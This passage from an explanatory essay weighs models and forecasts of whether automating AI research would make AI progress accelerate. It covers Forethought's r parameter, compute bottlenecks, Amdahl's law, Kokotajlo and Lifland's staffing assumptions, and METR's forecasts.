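The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range widely, and the paper cites one of tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. Another estimate, 2.5-fold a year, would raise the threshold to 18 percent. It would also be higher if research effort has grown more than threefold, which is plausible now that companies use so many agents.

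Some algorithms may also help only when a model is trained with a lot of computing power. If so, companies without more chips might discover better algorithms but gain little from them.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might later fall below it. If AI can improve only some of the programs that training depends on, the remaining programs limit the total gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

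### The case for fast acceleration

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if AI could do all AI research. If every doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, progress still slows down in the example with two, six and 18 papers. One AI researcher takes two months for the first doubling, two take three months for the second, and four take 4.5 months for the third.

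If the number of papers needed for each doubling rises only from two to three to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop this at some point, but perhaps only after enormous progress. Doublings speed up if each takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slow down if each takes more.

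Forethought describes this with a number r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total work put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues, who cite those estimates, calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

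These estimates compare progress with the growth in research effort, which Forethought's example measures by the number of researchers. But experiment compute was growing at the same time. Suppose that labour and compute contributed equally, both grew at the same rate, and σ is 1. If compute then stops growing while labour continues at the same rate, research effort grows half as fast and an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. If σ is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually holds back progress even more.

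Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps if small experiments are informative enough. Whitfill and Wu point out that it doesn't help if experiments have to grow along with the leading models, because the company would use the same improvements to build larger models. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. How much compute an informative experiment needs may matter more to this debate than how well agents code.

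Slower progress could still be very fast by today's standards. In one of Forethought's calculations, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes another obstacle: a limit on how much research can proceed at the same time. A thousand AI researchers can't finish a sequence of experiments a thousand times as fast if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Like coordination overhead, this limit reduces the benefit of a larger workforce, whether of people or agents.

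Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, argue that better AI can speed up AI progress through more than software. It can also help design chips, and the economic growth it brings can pay for more chips and research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth becomes infinite in the model. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The result is this extreme partly because the simulation starts with software research that needs no people, which no AI company has achieved.

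The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what today's partly automated research can sustain, while Forethought and Davidson and colleagues ask what full automation would do. The 9 percent estimate is weak evidence about a laboratory whose AI can supply its own judgement.

### What the models assume about staff

None of these models forecasts how many people AI companies will employ. Cunningham and colleagues hold the number of people fixed to find out whether AI alone could keep progress accelerating, so their model does not address whether a company would want to hire more. Whitfill and Wu analyse what happens once AI can perfectly replace human researchers. People remain in their equation but soon become a negligible part of the workforce.

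Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched top researchers and took as much computing power to run as today's models, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers or more. If the company employed 3,000 people alongside three million equally good AI researchers, the people would supply only about 0.1 percent of the labour, so hiring more of them would hardly affect the pace of research.

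In Burtsev's model, more researchers or chips speed up progress but don't by themselves change whether each improvement in AI leads to a larger one. A company could therefore expand its staff and advance quickly without self-sustaining acceleration.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe in more detail what people would do at each stage. They first imagine a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does all the coding in AI research far faster than the company's best engineers. Leading human scientists direct large teams of these agents. Coding becomes about 100 times as fast, but research only about five times as fast, because experiments still take time and people still choose them.

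Under Amdahl's law, a fivefold speedup would require coding to take up about 81 percent of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach that speedup mainly by assuming that agents use their extra labour to save compute. They expect companies to give the most important project all the chips for a while, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they waste a run. In terms of the small model, they assume that labour can replace compute fairly well, which is also when a company would want more people to direct the agents.

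AI companies may be selective about whom they hire, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. The median answer was 6.25 times. The two attribute a factor of just over three to choosing better experiments. If that is roughly right, a company short of chips gains much more from a few people with excellent judgement than from many with average judgement.

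At the next stage, a "superhuman AI researcher" can do everything the best human researcher can do. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that "all the labor is automated" at this point, and they expect research to go 25 times as fast. They imagine a company running 200,000 copies of this AI on 5 percent of its computing power. In their scenario, AI goes from helping human researchers to replacing them as soon as it acquires judgement.

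### Forecasts

In August 2025, METR published forecasts from a small panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. METR asked them about the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8 percent. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so at three times the pace it would grow 1,000-fold a year.

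METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace by October 2026. That finding uses a different measure and covers one company, but it makes 8 percent look low, since more than two years of the forecast period remained. A threefold acceleration would not by itself mean that AI had replaced researchers, because in the small model people with good tools can also triple their output.

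Chan and colleagues extrapolated recent trends and tentatively expected AI to be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They wrote that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, their term for years of AI progress compressed into months or less, but they expected the gap to keep narrowing.

*Takeoff Forecast* has the fastest timetable. It assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and gives July 2027 as the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, with an 80 percent range from March 2027 to March 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged in December 2025 that these dates depend heavily on intuition, and have since published a new model. March 2027 also looks early for a superhuman coder, because OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of their two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026.

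The gap between the two dates matters more for jobs than the dates themselves. On this timetable, AI would take over all the coding only about four months before it could also supply the judgement, and four months is too short for a company to train new people to direct its agents.
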